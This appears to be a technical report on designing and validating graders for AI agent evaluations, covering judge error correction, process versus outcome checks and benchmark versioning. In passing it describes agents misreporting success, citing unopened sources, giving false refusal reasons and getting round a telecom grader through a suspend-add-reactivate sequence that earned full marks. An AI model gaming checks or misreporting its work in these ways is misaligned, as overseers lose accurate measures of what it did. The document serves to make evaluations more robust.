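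Human reviewers found nine recurring problems in the first batch, and the automated check had caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, while the check reported no failures. Many of the missed problems involved several turns. In one test, the customer mentioned a dairy allergy after filling the cart and then asked to confirm the order anyway.

The judge may have noticed problems despite the zero, because the pass-or-fail verdict didn't use its scores. The judge could score only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed assertion. In a later set of 220, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in each of 125 conversations, but none of those 125 failed. Of the notes, 114 described a problem with the cart or with confirming an order, and the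 system filed 113 of those under tone of voice.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detected the defects but the system discarded its notes. That explains why the check reported nothing, but it doesn't show that the notes were correct. Two people independently labelled 80 conversations, and one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%), while the judge had written notes on 57% of the larger set. If the 80 are typical, many of the notes were false alarms, and using them to decide the verdict would have failed many good conversations.

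The two human reviewers also missed defects. They agreed on 90% of the 80 conversations, with a kappa of 0.61. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reviewer had found a real defect that the other had overlooked. A single reviewer therefore probably undercounts defects.

### Correcting a score for grader error

If an evaluator knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, it is possible to correct the reported success rate. Let p be the true share of good runs, f the share of good runs that the grader fails, and g the share of bad runs that it passes. The measured success rate, m, combines the good runs and the bad runs that pass:

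m = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g

Expanding this gives m = g + p(1 − f − g), and therefore

p = (m − g) / (1 − f − g)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same formula for LLM judges, using the rates of correct verdicts, 1 − f and 1 − g.

The denominator is the grader's pass rate on good runs minus its pass rate on bad runs. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad runs equally often. The differences in the *trajectory-judge* table measure the same thing on matched pairs.

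For the benchmark's scoring in the τ²-bench runs, false passes were 7.0% of all runs and false fails were 11.2%. Dividing by the shares of bad and good runs gives g = 0.070 / 0.432 = 0.162 and f = 0.112 / 0.568 = 0.197. The benchmark passed 53.4% of all runs, so the corrected success rate is

p = (0.534 − 0.162) / (1 − 0.197 − 0.162) = 0.372 / 0.641 = 0.58

This is close to the 57% in the labelled sample. For the small judge, g is 0.924 and f is 0.032, and the judge passed 95.6% of all runs:

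p = (0.956 − 0.924) / (1 − 0.032 − 0.924) ≈ 0.7

The judge's pass rate in the weighted sample was 94.9%, and the formula then gives 0.57. A difference of less than one point in the measured rate therefore changes the answer by about 15 points. The formula divides by about 0.045, which multiplies any error in the numerator by about 22.

#### How uncertain the correction is

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in f and g as well as m. Its width is inversely proportional to the denominator. Applying the paper's variance formula to the 120 labelled runs, ignoring the weights and the repeated tasks, gives a margin of about 11 points either side for the benchmark's scoring. The judge's margin is more than 80 points, so its interval covers every possible success rate.

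By a similarly rough calculation, the human labels alone have a margin of about 9 points, so in this case correcting the automatic scores gives no more precision than reporting the labels. The correction is more useful when an evaluator can estimate f and g once and apply them to many new runs.

The number of labels needed depends on the grader. Lee and colleagues consider a judge that fails 10% of good runs and passes 30% of bad ones, with a measured success rate of 30%. They calculate that getting an interval less than 10 points wide takes about 200 labelled examples, even with unlimited unlabelled runs. It can help to label more of one kind of run. For example, if most runs are bad, an error in estimating how often the judge passes bad runs affects the result more than an error in estimating how often it fails good ones.

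Another method, PPI++, stays steadier when the judge is poor. It starts from the human success rate in the labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's pass rates on the unlabelled and labelled runs:

p = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the new runs − judge's rate in the sample)

The weight λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. With the small judge's figures, the formula gives 0.568 + λ × (0.956 − 0.949). Any λ between 0 and 1 changes the estimate by less than one percentage point, because the judge passes nearly everything and its verdicts add little information to the human labels.

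#### Reusing error rates for another agent

Correcting one agent's scores with values of f and g measured on another agent's runs can put the wrong model ahead, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, the denominator was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. Using the same error rates for both models could produce a confident conclusion that the better one was worse.

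The same risk probably applies to agents. Advani reports that false successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures in the τ²-bench collection and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. If a judge tends to pass runs that end confidently, it will pass more of Qwen's bad runs than of GPT-5.2's, and a shared g would make Qwen look better than it is. Fiedler recommends labelling some outputs from each model and comparing the denominators before using the same error rates across models.

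#### When the grader passes everything

The correction also fails when a grader reports no failures, as the coffee brand's check did. With m = 1, the formula gives (1 − g) / (1 − f − g), which is at least 1 for any usable grader. The corrected success rate would be 100% or higher for a batch in which people had confirmed 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues point out that a check that flags nothing leaves nothing to correct, so the only way to estimate the defect rate is for people to review some of the conversations that passed.

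## How should a designer choose the checks for a given task?

Human labels can correct a score for a grader's mistakes, but someone still has to decide what the grader should check. Published advice seems to conflict. Some developers recommend grading what the agent produced, not the steps it took. Others argue that the steps can make a good-looking result unacceptable.

### The case for grading the result

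In January 2026, Anthropic warned developers against the "common instinct" to check that an agent made specific tool calls in the right order. It had found such tests "too rigid", because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designer didn't think of.

Anthropic's sketch of a refund evaluation requires particular tool calls, including an identity check. Its sketch of a coding evaluation, in which the agent fixes a security hole in a login system, requires calls to read a source file, edit a file and run the tests. Both sketches are illustrations, and Anthropic says that coding evaluations usually rely on unit tests and a rubric for code quality. The identity check matters more than the coding calls. It matters whether the agent checked who was asking even when the refund reaches the right account, but it hardly matters whether the agent ran the tests if the repaired code passes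 the grader's tests.

In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google developers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) also recommend outcome-based checks for complex tasks, such as an LLM judge that decides whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely. They accept strict assertions about tool calls when a task is simple and has one optimal solution. In their example, a user asks about the weather in Mountain View, California, and the test fails unless the agent searches the web. The assertion is reasonable because no agent can know today's weather from memory. But if the agent also had a dedicated weather tool, the test would wrongly fail a run that used that tool instead of searching.

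OpenAI's guide *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals* (Kundel and Chua, 2026) divides checks into outcome, process, style and efficiency, and advises keeping only a short list that every run must pass. Its example is a set of instructions for building a small web app. One process check searches the log for `npm install`, the command that downloads the software the app needs. The sample code counts the command as soon as it starts, so a failed installation would pass. The check would also wrongly fail an agent that typed `npm i`, the standard short form. A successful start of the app is better evidence that the installation worked, and the instructions already include it in their definition of done.

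### The case for grading the procedure

Cao and colleagues reply that "production systems must categorically reject" some completed tasks. They object to scoring methods that let a good result make up for a violation.

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from banking. A customer phones to report an unauthorised transaction, and two agents each file a dispute. The bank requires written confirmation of such reports, so under Regulation E, a US banking rule, it must tell the customer during the call that confirmation is required and where to send it. Only one agent does so. The dispute records are identical, but the other agent's customer doesn't know that the bank is waiting for a letter.

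CXBench turns each legal duty into a rule card that gives the source, when the duty applies, what the agent must do and what evidence in the trajectory would show that it did. For the banking notice, the grader checks that the agent gave the information before asking the customer to confirm a draft of the dispute. About four in five of the runs with a correct outcome broke at least one such requirement.

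*Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to research questions and argues that benchmarks should include a checklist of recommended steps as well as the right answer. One of its questions asks how many points the Formula 1 drivers over 28 scored in a particular race. An agent built on GPT-4.1 gave the right answer, 46, and completed 11 of the 12 steps on the checklist. It missed the last step because it added up the points without running code. That step had a high weight, so the agent's compliance score was 84 out of 100. An agent built on GPT-4.1 mini scored 97 for compliance but got the answer wrong.

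Gritta and colleagues defend the penalty because their protocol made the code tool mandatory, whether or not it should have. But a designer has to decide whether the tool should be mandatory before writing the check. If the worry is that the agent's arithmetic is unreliable without the tool, testing it on more sums would show how often it gets them wrong.

### Required steps and customary steps

A designer can resolve most of the disagreement by separating steps that a rule requires from steps that are merely usual. The designer can then accept both Anthropic and Google's objection to enforcing the usual steps and Yu and colleagues' objection to ignoring the required ones. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly distinguishes goals that can be reached in many equally valid ways from environments that deliberately impose rules on how the agent reaches the goal,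 though it adds that the boundary is often blurred.

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) introduces AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses LLM judges to apply them. In one run, an airline customer with seven reservations asked the agent to find the conflicting ones and cancel the duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two, and τ²-bench gave it full credit. AgentPex gave it 85 out of 100. Among other things, it flagged four messages in which the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool at the same time, which the instructions forbid. It also flagged the agent for not looking up the reservations again after cancelling them. That step came from a plan AgentPex had predicted from the customer's request, not from the airline's rules.

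The predicted step may still be the more useful one. Sharma and colleagues point out that a tool can fail silently, and an agent that never looks again won't notice. An ordinary outcome check won't expose this habit if the tools in the test environment always work. The airline could require the second lookup, or the designer could add a task in which `cancel_reservation` reports success but leaves the booking in place, so that the end state shows whether the agent noticed. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tasks on a simulated phone, tests robustness in a similar way by making some tool calls fail at random.

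Designers can also disagree about whose rules count. In CXBench's default setup, the surrounding software submits a dispute after the customer confirms the draft. The benchmark's designers chose to require this confirmation; it is not a legal requirement. When GPT-5.4 had to submit disputes itself, the share of runs that passed both the outcome and the process checks fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. The share rose to 18.3% after Yu and colleagues removed the checks on how the dispute was submitted, so those checks accounted for almost all of the drop. A bank might have good reasons for such controls, but the designer should record whether each requirement comes from the law, the company or the benchmark.

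### Seven questions, in order

Using the following questions, a designer can start with checks on the result and add checks on the agent's path only where the result leaves something unsettled. Im likewise advises teams to define the property they want to measure before they compare graders.

1. Can the acceptable results be specified? If they can, the designer should check for all of them. In one airline task, the original τ-bench key accepted only a new booking with no checked bags. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, corrected the key to accept 0, 3, 6 or 9 bags. If nobody can list the acceptable results, as with a report, the designer needs criteria for judging the product.

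2. Could an unacceptable run leave the same result? It helps to imagine an agent that is careless, one that cheats and one that does nothing. If none of them could produce an acceptable result, an outcome check is enough. Otherwise, the designer can look for a task in which the bad behaviour changes the result, such as a refund request from an impostor. If there is no such task, or it covers only some of the cases, the evaluation also needs a check on the path.

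3. Is the step required, or only customary? The designer should be able to point to the sentence in the law, the policy or the request that requires it. Facts can also make a step necessary, as when only a live source can give today's weather. If neither applies, the step shouldn't affect the verdict unless the policy's owner makes it a rule.

4. How many valid paths are there? If one call is the only right answer, the grader can match that call. If there are a few paths, the designer can list them, though it is easy to leave some out. The original key for another airline task gave one order for changing the flights, the passenger and the bags, and the corrected key gives three. If there are many paths, it is safer to test a condition that every valid path meets, such as a successful identity check before the refund.

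5. Can the log settle the matter without a judge? Code can check which calls the agent made, with what arguments and results, and in what order. Deciding whether a message misled the customer usually takes a judge or a person. In CXBench, 71% of the runs with a correct outcome and a failed process failed only because of the LLM judge, so the result depends heavily on that judge's accuracy. Sometimes the designer can change the tools to avoid this. If the agent had to send the banking notice through a tool with fixed wording, the log would show whether it did.

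6. How costly is each error, and can the action be undone? A false pass matters more if the agent sends money than if it saves a draft that a person will read. A false fail can be costly too, because it wastes the reviewer's time and may lead the team to reject a better agent.

7. Is the suite for release decisions or for diagnosis? A release suite should fail a run only for faults that the owner wouldn't accept in use. A diagnostic suite can also record customary steps, because a change in them may explain why a score moved. Mullen and Gunderman recommend using both small tests of behaviour and full benchmarks, which measure whether the agent completed the whole task. They advise against blocking a code change because of one run of a behavioural test, since the results are noisy, and prefer to follow pass rates over large batches.

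### Four tasks

The table applies the first six questions to four tasks. The seventh depends on the suite and not on the task.

| Question | Bug fix | $60 refund | Request to refuse | Research report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the acceptable results be specified? | Largely, through tests | Yes: one refund and one email | Yes: no refund, and a ticket if the policy asks for one | Only through criteria |
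| Could a bad run leave the same result? | Yes, by copying a known fix | Yes, by skipping the identity check | Yes, by giving a false reason | Yes, by citing a page the agent never opened |
| Which steps are required? | Usually none | A successful identity check before the refund | An honest reason for refusing | Opening the sources it cites |
| How many valid paths are there? | Very many | At least a dozen | Many | Very many |
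| Can the log settle the matter? | Usually, along with the tests | Yes | For attempted calls, but not for the reason | For the pages opened, but not for whether they support the claims |
| Can the action be undone? | Yes, before deployment | Often not | A forbidden refund often can't | Not once someone has acted on it |

For the bug fix, the grader should run tests on the final code and ignore the order in which the agent read and edited files. It should also ignore whether the agent ran the tests itself, although a diagnostic suite could record this. Removing old solutions from the environment makes copying harder without requiring the grader to check the agent's steps. If the agent can deploy its own change, the project may require a person's approval first, and the grader would then have to check that the log shows this approval before the deployment.

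For the refund, the designer needs the outcome check and one rule requiring that an identity check for the order's owner succeed before the agent requests the refund. The verdict shouldn't depend on when the agent reads the order.

For the request to refuse, such as a $150 refund when the limit is $100, Im's write rule is a cheap starting point, and it also names the type of error:

| | Agent made a write call | Agent made no write call |
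|---|---|---|
| Task calls for a write | Correct action | Missed action |
| Task calls for no write | Premature commitment | Correct refusal |

This rule needs one fact per task, while a full comparison needs the whole expected database. But the rule can't distinguish a real refusal from a crash, or a useful hand-off ticket from an empty one. Where the policy requires a record of the refusal, the end state can contain better evidence. Panavas and colleagues checked for such records in the task where the lab result was one day too old. Their criteria require that the insurer receives no email, the audit log contains a hold and the right chat channel contains an alert. An agent that did nothing would meet only the first criterion. In the lamp shop example, a judge would still have to decide whether the agent's stated reason was true.

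For the research report, the grader can use the log to check whether the agent opened every page it cites, but a judge or a person has to assess how well the report supports its claims and covers the topic. The number and order of searches shouldn't matter. If the report contains a total, recalculating it is more informative than checking whether the agent used a calculator. Gritta and colleagues also suggest weighting checks by risk. For example, the grader might excuse an agent for skipping a search because it remembered the web address, but not for stating a critical fact from memory without opening the page.

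### When an exact sequence is worth its cost

Suppose the lamp shop's agent completes 1,000 refunds with the right end state but skips identity verification in 50 of them. The designer tries two checks on the path. The first requires the exact expected sequence of tool calls, and the second requires only that identity verification come before the refund.

| Check | Violations caught, of 50 | Valid runs rejected, of 950 | Reported success rate |
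|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check only | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Outcome check and precedence rule | 48 | 5 | 94.7% |
| Outcome check and exact sequence | 50 | 200 | 75.0% |

The true success rate is 95%, so the precedence rule gives by far the best estimate. A team might still prefer the exact sequence if a missed violation were costly enough. Let P be the cost of a false pass and F the cost of a false fail. The precedence rule leaves two false passes and five false fails, and the exact sequence leaves only 200 false fails. The exact sequence is cheaper when

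200F < 2P + 5F, which means P > 97.5F.

The exact sequence catches two more violations but rejects 195 more valid runs, or 97.5 for each extra violation caught. If clearing a false fail takes $10 of a reviewer's time, the exact sequence is worth using only if a false pass costs more than $975, far more than one $60 refund. But a violation missed in testing may recur with many real customers, so P should also include the expected cost of those later refunds.

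A designer should compare the exact-sequence check with the best alternative, which here is the precedence rule. Comparing it with the outcome check alone would make it look much better, because it catches 50 violations and rejects 200 valid runs, or only four valid runs for each violation.

The threshold depends heavily on how many violations the precedence rule missed, which was two in this sample. If it had missed one, the threshold would be 195, and if it had missed four, about 49. A sample with only 50 violations is too small to estimate the rule's miss rate precisely. The threshold also rises as violations become rarer. If the agent skipped verification in only 5 of 1,000 runs and the checks kept the same error rates, requiring the exact sequence would reject about 1,020 more valid runs for each extra violation caught.

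Before requiring the exact sequence, the designer should read the two runs that the precedence rule missed. If the agent verified someone other than the account holder in both, the designer could extend the rule to compare the verified customer's number with the account holder's. The rule would then catch every violation in the sample, and the exact sequence would have no advantage.

### Concentrating on write calls

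A long run can contain dozens of calls, and the designer can't write a rule for each one. Cuadron and colleagues give some reason to start with the write calls, which made up only 14–18% of the steps in their τ-bench runs. They compared the number of write calls and the number of other calls in each run with those in a successful reference run for the same task, then used logistic regression to estimate how each difference was related to success.

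| Model | Domain | Odds ratio per write-call difference | Odds ratio per other-call difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Retail | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Airline | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Retail | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | 0.04 | 0.81 |

The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and each additional difference multiplies them by the odds ratio. If an agent has a 75% chance of success, its odds are 3. An odds ratio of 0.04 reduces them to 0.12, or about an 11% chance, while a ratio of 0.81 lowers the chance to about 71%. The effect of the other calls was not statistically significant in three of the six comparisons.

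This result follows partly from τ-bench's database comparison. A run with an extra write call will usually fail that comparison, while an extra or skipped read often doesn't affect the outcome. The regression is therefore good evidence about where wrong end states come from, but it doesn't show that skipped reads are harmless.

The regression also uses only the number of calls, so a $600 refund in place of a $60 one adds nothing to the difference. Cuadron and colleagues define a "decisive deviation" as the first point at which a failed run departs from a successful one, but the regression doesn't identify such points. Under that definition, a harmless early difference could also count as decisive even though the mistake came later.

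An experiment in the same study adds some support: having the simulated customer confirm each write call raised Qwen3-Thinking's success rate on the corrected airline tasks from 58.0% to 68.7%. The improvement may have come partly from the confirmation message itself, which gave the customer a chance to correct misunderstandings.

Gaia2's grader checks only write calls. *ARE* (2025), which describes the software behind the benchmark, explains that agents can gather information in different ways and still make the right writes. The grader matches each expected write call to one the agent made, then checks that the call came after those it depends on and within any time limit. On 450 hand-labelled runs, it agreed with the human labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for an LLM judge alone. Since the grader ignores reads, this agreement suggests that reads rarely decided the human verdict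 on these tasks. They may matter more in customer service, where the policy often requires a lookup before a write.

Gaia2's grader can also be stricter than an end-state check. It requires the agent to use each write tool exactly as many times as expected, so an agent that puts a meeting at the wrong time and then corrects it can fail even if the final calendar is right. This rule is sensible if invitations went out with the wrong time, but too strict for a private calendar.

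Checking only the content of write calls would miss several kinds of failure:

- The agent skips a required read, as in the near misses that Kang and colleagues counted.
- The agent reads something it shouldn't and changes nothing. Flynt's GroundEval detects such reads in the log without a judge.
- The agent misinforms the customer or reveals private data in a message.
- The agent makes several write calls that are each permitted but together break the policy. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) lists cumulative sums as one type, and the lamp shop's two $75 refunds would be an example.
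- The agent never makes a write call that the task needed, which leaves the grader with no call to examine.

Messages are easy to overlook because they don't change the database. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a strong model reviews a weaker model's write calls before they run. The strong model also reviews the final message when that is the answer the benchmark grades, but the system sends replies to simulated customers without review, even though the agent can't take them back. On τ²-bench, holding these replies for review more than tripled the number of calls to the strong model and didn't improve quality. An evaluator can check messages after the run without interrupting the conversation, so the extra calls are a weaker reason to ignore what the agent told the customer.

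Cao and colleagues divide an agent's actions into reads, writes and communication. They audit reads for privacy and authorisation, writes for compliance and whether they can be undone, and communication for accuracy. A designer can start by identifying the information and consent that the policy requires before each write call, then add separate rules for forbidden reads and for what the agent must tell the customer.

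## How can different checks be combined in one suite?

If an evaluation compares databases and also checks whether the agent followed a rule about identity checks, each run produces two results, which the designer must combine into one score. The way to combine them can vary by task. In τ²-bench, for example, each task specifies which checks count. The benchmark's history also shows how changing the checks affects old scores.

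### Each task names its own checks

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), who introduced the benchmark in *τ²-Bench*, list five kinds of check:

- a comparison of the final database with the expected one
- assertions about the end state
- a search for information that the agent had to give the customer
- statements about the conversation, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue"
- a test of whether every expected call appears in the trajectory.

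A task can use any of these, and the reward is the product of the results, as in τ-bench.

The telecom tasks show why the list should vary. A customer's phone isn't working, and the agent has to get it working again. If mobile data is off, the assertions require that it is on at the end and that a speed test gives an excellent result. They don't check how the agent got the customer to turn it on. But if the SIM card is locked with a PIN, the agent can't fix it and should transfer the customer to a human. The phone still doesn't work after the transfer, so assertions about the phone can't be used to distinguish a transfer from doing nothing. *Banking Data And Task Explorer*, a guide to the benchmark's code, explains that the program that generates the tasks therefore makes the transfer call a required action.

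In release v0.2.0, from October 2025, 94 of the 114 telecom tasks use assertions alone and 20 add required actions. These counts come from *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (Wang, Zhang and Liu, 2026), a study of faster attention methods that documents its benchmarks' scoring in detail. The 20 are almost certainly problems that the agent can't fix, because the generator adds an action check only when a fault has no fix. The full set of 2,285 generated tasks contains only 32 of these, but 20 could end up in the sample because Barres and colleagues balanced it by type of problem and number of faults. Their paper states that telecom uses only assertions, which leaves out the action check.

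An agent that transferred every customer immediately should pass all 20 transfer tasks, since the transfer is the only action in the answer key. It would then score 17.5% on the sample, compared with 1.4% on the full set. Barres and colleagues show the transfer tasks as a separate group in one of their charts, which makes such an agent easy to spot.

### Why scores from different releases don't compare

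Release v1.0.0, known as τ³-bench, followed in March 2026. It changed the scoring of the retail tasks.

| Domain | v0.2.0 | v1.0.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | Database and required information | The same |
| Retail (114 tasks) | Database and required information | 112 tasks: database and judged statements; 2 tasks: database alone |
| Telecom (114 tasks) | 94 tasks: assertions; 20 tasks: assertions and required actions | The same |

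Scoring for 112 retail tasks includes an LLM judge's check of listed statements, but only 40 of those tasks list any. The other 72 leave the judge nothing to reject, so their scores in effect depend on the database alone. An agent can now pass one of these tasks by making the right return, even if it leaves out the amounts the customer asked for. Scores on the 40 tasks with statements now include the judge's mistakes.

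The tasks also changed. Sierra (2026), which maintains the benchmark, announced the fixes in *τ³-Bench* and credited outside audits, especially one from Amazon, and suggestions from users, including several from Anthropic. Amazon's audit is based on the analysis by Cuadron and colleagues. Sierra's README lists more than 75 fixes, which remove wrong expected actions, clarify ambiguous instructions, correct impossible constraints or add missing fallback behaviour. Correcting an answer key can raise or lower an agent's score.

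Some retail and airline tasks changed but kept their old identifiers, so a script that matches results by identifier would compare different tasks without warning. Suppose one agent scored 70% on the old retail tasks and another scores 75% on the new ones. Five points is about six tasks out of 114, and repairing six tasks that wrongly failed the first agent would produce the same gain. Wang and colleagues therefore label every result with its release and compare only results from the same release. Both releases remain in use. EvalScope installs v0.2.0 for its τ²-bench evaluation and offers v1.0.0 as a separate benchmark.

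Terminal-Bench better shows how much repairs can change a score. Version 2.1 changed 28 tasks, and Terminal-Bench (2026) attributes the largest gains to tasks that agents had failed because of outside changes, too few computing resources or faulty specifications. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) gives pass rates before and after, averaged over all the agents tested. On `polyglot-c-py`, the rate rose from 5% to 80%. That task and two others with similar jumps add about 2.3 points to the average over the benchmark's 89 tasks, though no agent improved. On `overfull-hbox`, the rate fell from 53% to 37%, because a broken build had left the old grader without the correct answer, so it accepted outputs that the repaired grader rejects. Many of the other changes were only a few points and could be noise.

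*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes a stricter way to manage such corrections. Each release has a manifest that fixes the versions of the tasks, websites, code and virtual machines. The maintainers issue corrections as new releases rather than editing published ones, and every run records which release it used.

A company should apply the same discipline to its own suite. If the lamp shop lowers its refund limit from $100 to $80, the right response to a $95 request changes from a refund to a hand-off, so an agent that passed last month by giving the refund would now fail. The team can regrade its saved runs if only the grading has changed, but if the task or the policy has changed, it has to run the old agent again on the new version to get a fair comparison.

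### What each way of combining checks hides

Suppose the lamp shop applies five checks to the $60 refund. The table shows four imperfect runs. In the third, the agent verifies the customer, then stops and politely says that it hasn't issued the refund.

| Run | Right refund | Email sent | No refund without identity check | No false statement | Courteous | All must pass | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
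| Curt | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | fail | 0.8 |
| Unverified | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | fail | 0.8 |
| Stopped early | no | no | yes | yes | yes | fail | 0.6 |
| Silent | no | no | yes | yes | no | fail | 0.4 |

Requiring every check to pass is the safest rule, but here it hides all the differences between the runs. A developer who sees four failures can't tell whether to work on the agent's politeness or its security.

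A weighted sum can hide the most serious fault. With equal weights, the curt run and the unverified run both score 0.8, so any pass mark accepts both or rejects both. Unequal weights can separate them. If the identity rule has a weight of 0.4, courtesy has 0.1 and the pass mark is 0.8, the unverified run scores 0.6 and fails while the curt run scores 0.9 and passes. Any check whose weight is greater than one minus the pass mark is a condition that every passing run must meet. Stating that condition explicitly is clearer, because a later change to the weights could remove it without anyone noticing.

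Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, since an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but doesn't process the refund is "meaningfully better than one that fails immediately". The last column shows that difference, but it also gives the silent agent 0.4 because doing nothing breaks no prohibitions. The silent agent's score drops to zero if a rule is counted only when the run gave the agent a chance to break it.

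Partial credit also doesn't show how many customers got what they needed. An average of 0.75 could mean that three-quarters of runs were perfect and the rest achieved nothing, or that every run missed one step out of four. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) avoids this by reporting two figures for τ²-bench, the success rate and the share of expected actions that the agent carried out. The second figure is a form of recall, though, so it doesn't fall when the agent makes harmful extra calls.

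Another option is to fail any run that breaks a hard condition and give the rest a quality score, as Cognition does for code in FrontierCode 2.0. With courtesy as the only quality criterion, the curt run passes with a low score and the other three fail. This fits customer service well, because courtesy can't make up for paying an impostor. But if failed runs count as zero and the designer publishes only the average, 0.45 could mean that 45% of runs were perfect and the rest failed, or that 90% passed with an average quality score of 0.5. Publishing the pass rate and the average quality of passing runs separately removes the ambiguity.

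Separate reporting goes furthest in Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They average consistency, predictability and robustness into one reliability score but keep safety out of it, because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. They treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint. Their safety score is

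R_saf = 1 − (1 − S_comp)(1 − S_harm)

where S_comp is the share of tasks without a violation. 1 − S_harm is the average severity of the violations, which count as 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to how serious they are. An agent with a severe violation in 1% of tasks scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. An agent with a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25, which is also 0.99. Most businesses would much prefer the second agent, so even a score devoted to safety needs its two components beside it.

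Separate pass rates don't show whether the same runs pass all the checks. If 90% of runs reach the right end state and 90% follow the policy, the share that do both could be from 80% to 90%. The evaluator should also report the share of runs that pass every check.

### How false fails add up

Every check that a run must pass is another chance to reject a good run. Suppose six independent checks each wrongly reject 3% of good runs. An agent that never makes a mistake then passes

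0.97⁶ = 83%

of its runs. Its pass^4 is 0.97²⁴, or 48%. A team that looked only at the second figure would conclude that a faultless agent was unreliable.

The loss depends heavily on whether the false fails are independent. If all six checks wrongly reject the same runs, the agent still passes 97% of runs. If a false fail comes from a fault in the task, such as a wrong answer key, it recurs in every run of that task, so 17% of the tasks always fail and the average pass^4 stays at 83%. Real suites probably have both kinds of error. If a good agent never passes a task, that suggests the task is faulty. If it passes three times out of four, the cause could be a noisy judge or the agent itself.

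To keep a faultless agent's pass^4 at 95% with six independent checks, each check can wrongly reject only about 0.2% of good runs. Demonstrating a rate that low takes about 1,400 good runs with no false fails, which is impractical for an LLM judge that people have to validate by hand. Requiring fewer checks is easier. Code should decide the conditions that matter most, and matters of taste can go into the quality score, where one wrong verdict doesn't fail the run. Avoiding false fails is especially important for regression suites, which test whether an agent can still do what it did before. Anthropic expects those suites to pass nearly 100% of the time, so a built-in loss of 17 points would make them useless.

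### Testing the graders

Before any agent attempts a task, its designer can test the graders on four runs made by hand. The graders must pass a reference solution and a valid run that takes a different path, and they must fail a run in which the agent does nothing and a run with a single violation.

Wang and colleagues used the known fix as the reference solution and trained only on coding tasks where it passed every test. This check exposed a fault in one test harness, which restored certain files to their original versions before running the tests. In some tasks, the fix had changed those files, so the harness undid the correct fix and then failed it. A search found that 896 of 35,530 tasks were at risk.

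A reference solution can share its author's mistakes, so it doesn't replace human review. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a customer-service benchmark with emotional customers, replayed reference runs automatically. Its designers then reviewed all 580 tasks by hand and found that 101 (17%) needed correction. They also had someone attempt some of the tasks that every model had failed, to check that a person could do them.

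For the second test, Wang and colleagues applied a patch that left the bug in place and required at least one test to fail. Barres and colleagues ran a stronger version of this test on the telecom tasks, checking that a problem remained unsolved until every step of the solution was complete. When the agent should refuse a request, an agent that does nothing fails only if the task also requires a ticket or a reply.

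The third run should differ from the reference in ways that the policy allows. For the $60 refund, it could read the order and search the help pages before verifying the customer. If this run fails, the grader is checking for the author's habits, which the policy doesn't require.

The last run should be identical to a good one except for one violation. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) showed in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* why the other tests can't replace it. In τ²-bench's telecom domain, the description of the tool for adding mobile data requires an active phone line, but the code that should enforce this is disabled. Replaying ten reference solutions, five of them from telecom, did not reveal this because none involved adding data to an inactive line.

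Bellibatlu and colleagues then altered the reference runs of 1,120 telecom tasks so that the agent suspended the line, added the data and reactivated the line. The benchmark gave all 1,120 full marks. When they repaired the tool and replayed the same calls, the tool rejected the request to add data to the suspended line, and all 1,120 runs failed. The assertions test whether the line has the extra data but not whether the agent was allowed to add it. Real agents may rarely do this. The experiment shows that the grader couldn't catch it but doesn't measure how often it happens.

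Such a test can easily go wrong. Their first attempt suspended the line but didn't reactivate it, so the customer's phone no longer worked and 808 of the 1,120 runs failed even with the faulty tool. A designer who saw only those failures might have concluded that the grader had caught the violation. Designers should therefore confirm which check failed the run. Such a test is most important for any LLM judge in the suite, because the judges that Im tested passed many forbidden writes that a simple rule caught.

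The tools need testing as well. In MedAgentBench, a simulated medical records system, an agent that asks to change a record receives a reply that the request "executed successfully", but the record doesn't change. This simplification is documented, but the agent isn't told about it. The graders check the content of the request and never read the record back. An agent that tried to confirm its work would find the old record and might reasonably try again. In any suite, replaying the reference solution and then reading the data back would reveal this kind of fault.

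### Reading runs and stating the rules

Hand-made runs contain only the faults their author thought of, so someone also has to read real ones. Anthropic doesn't trust a score until a person has looked into the evaluation and read some of the trajectories. It expects failures to seem fair, meaning that it is clear what the agent did wrong. Passing runs should be read just as carefully, because nobody complains about a false pass.

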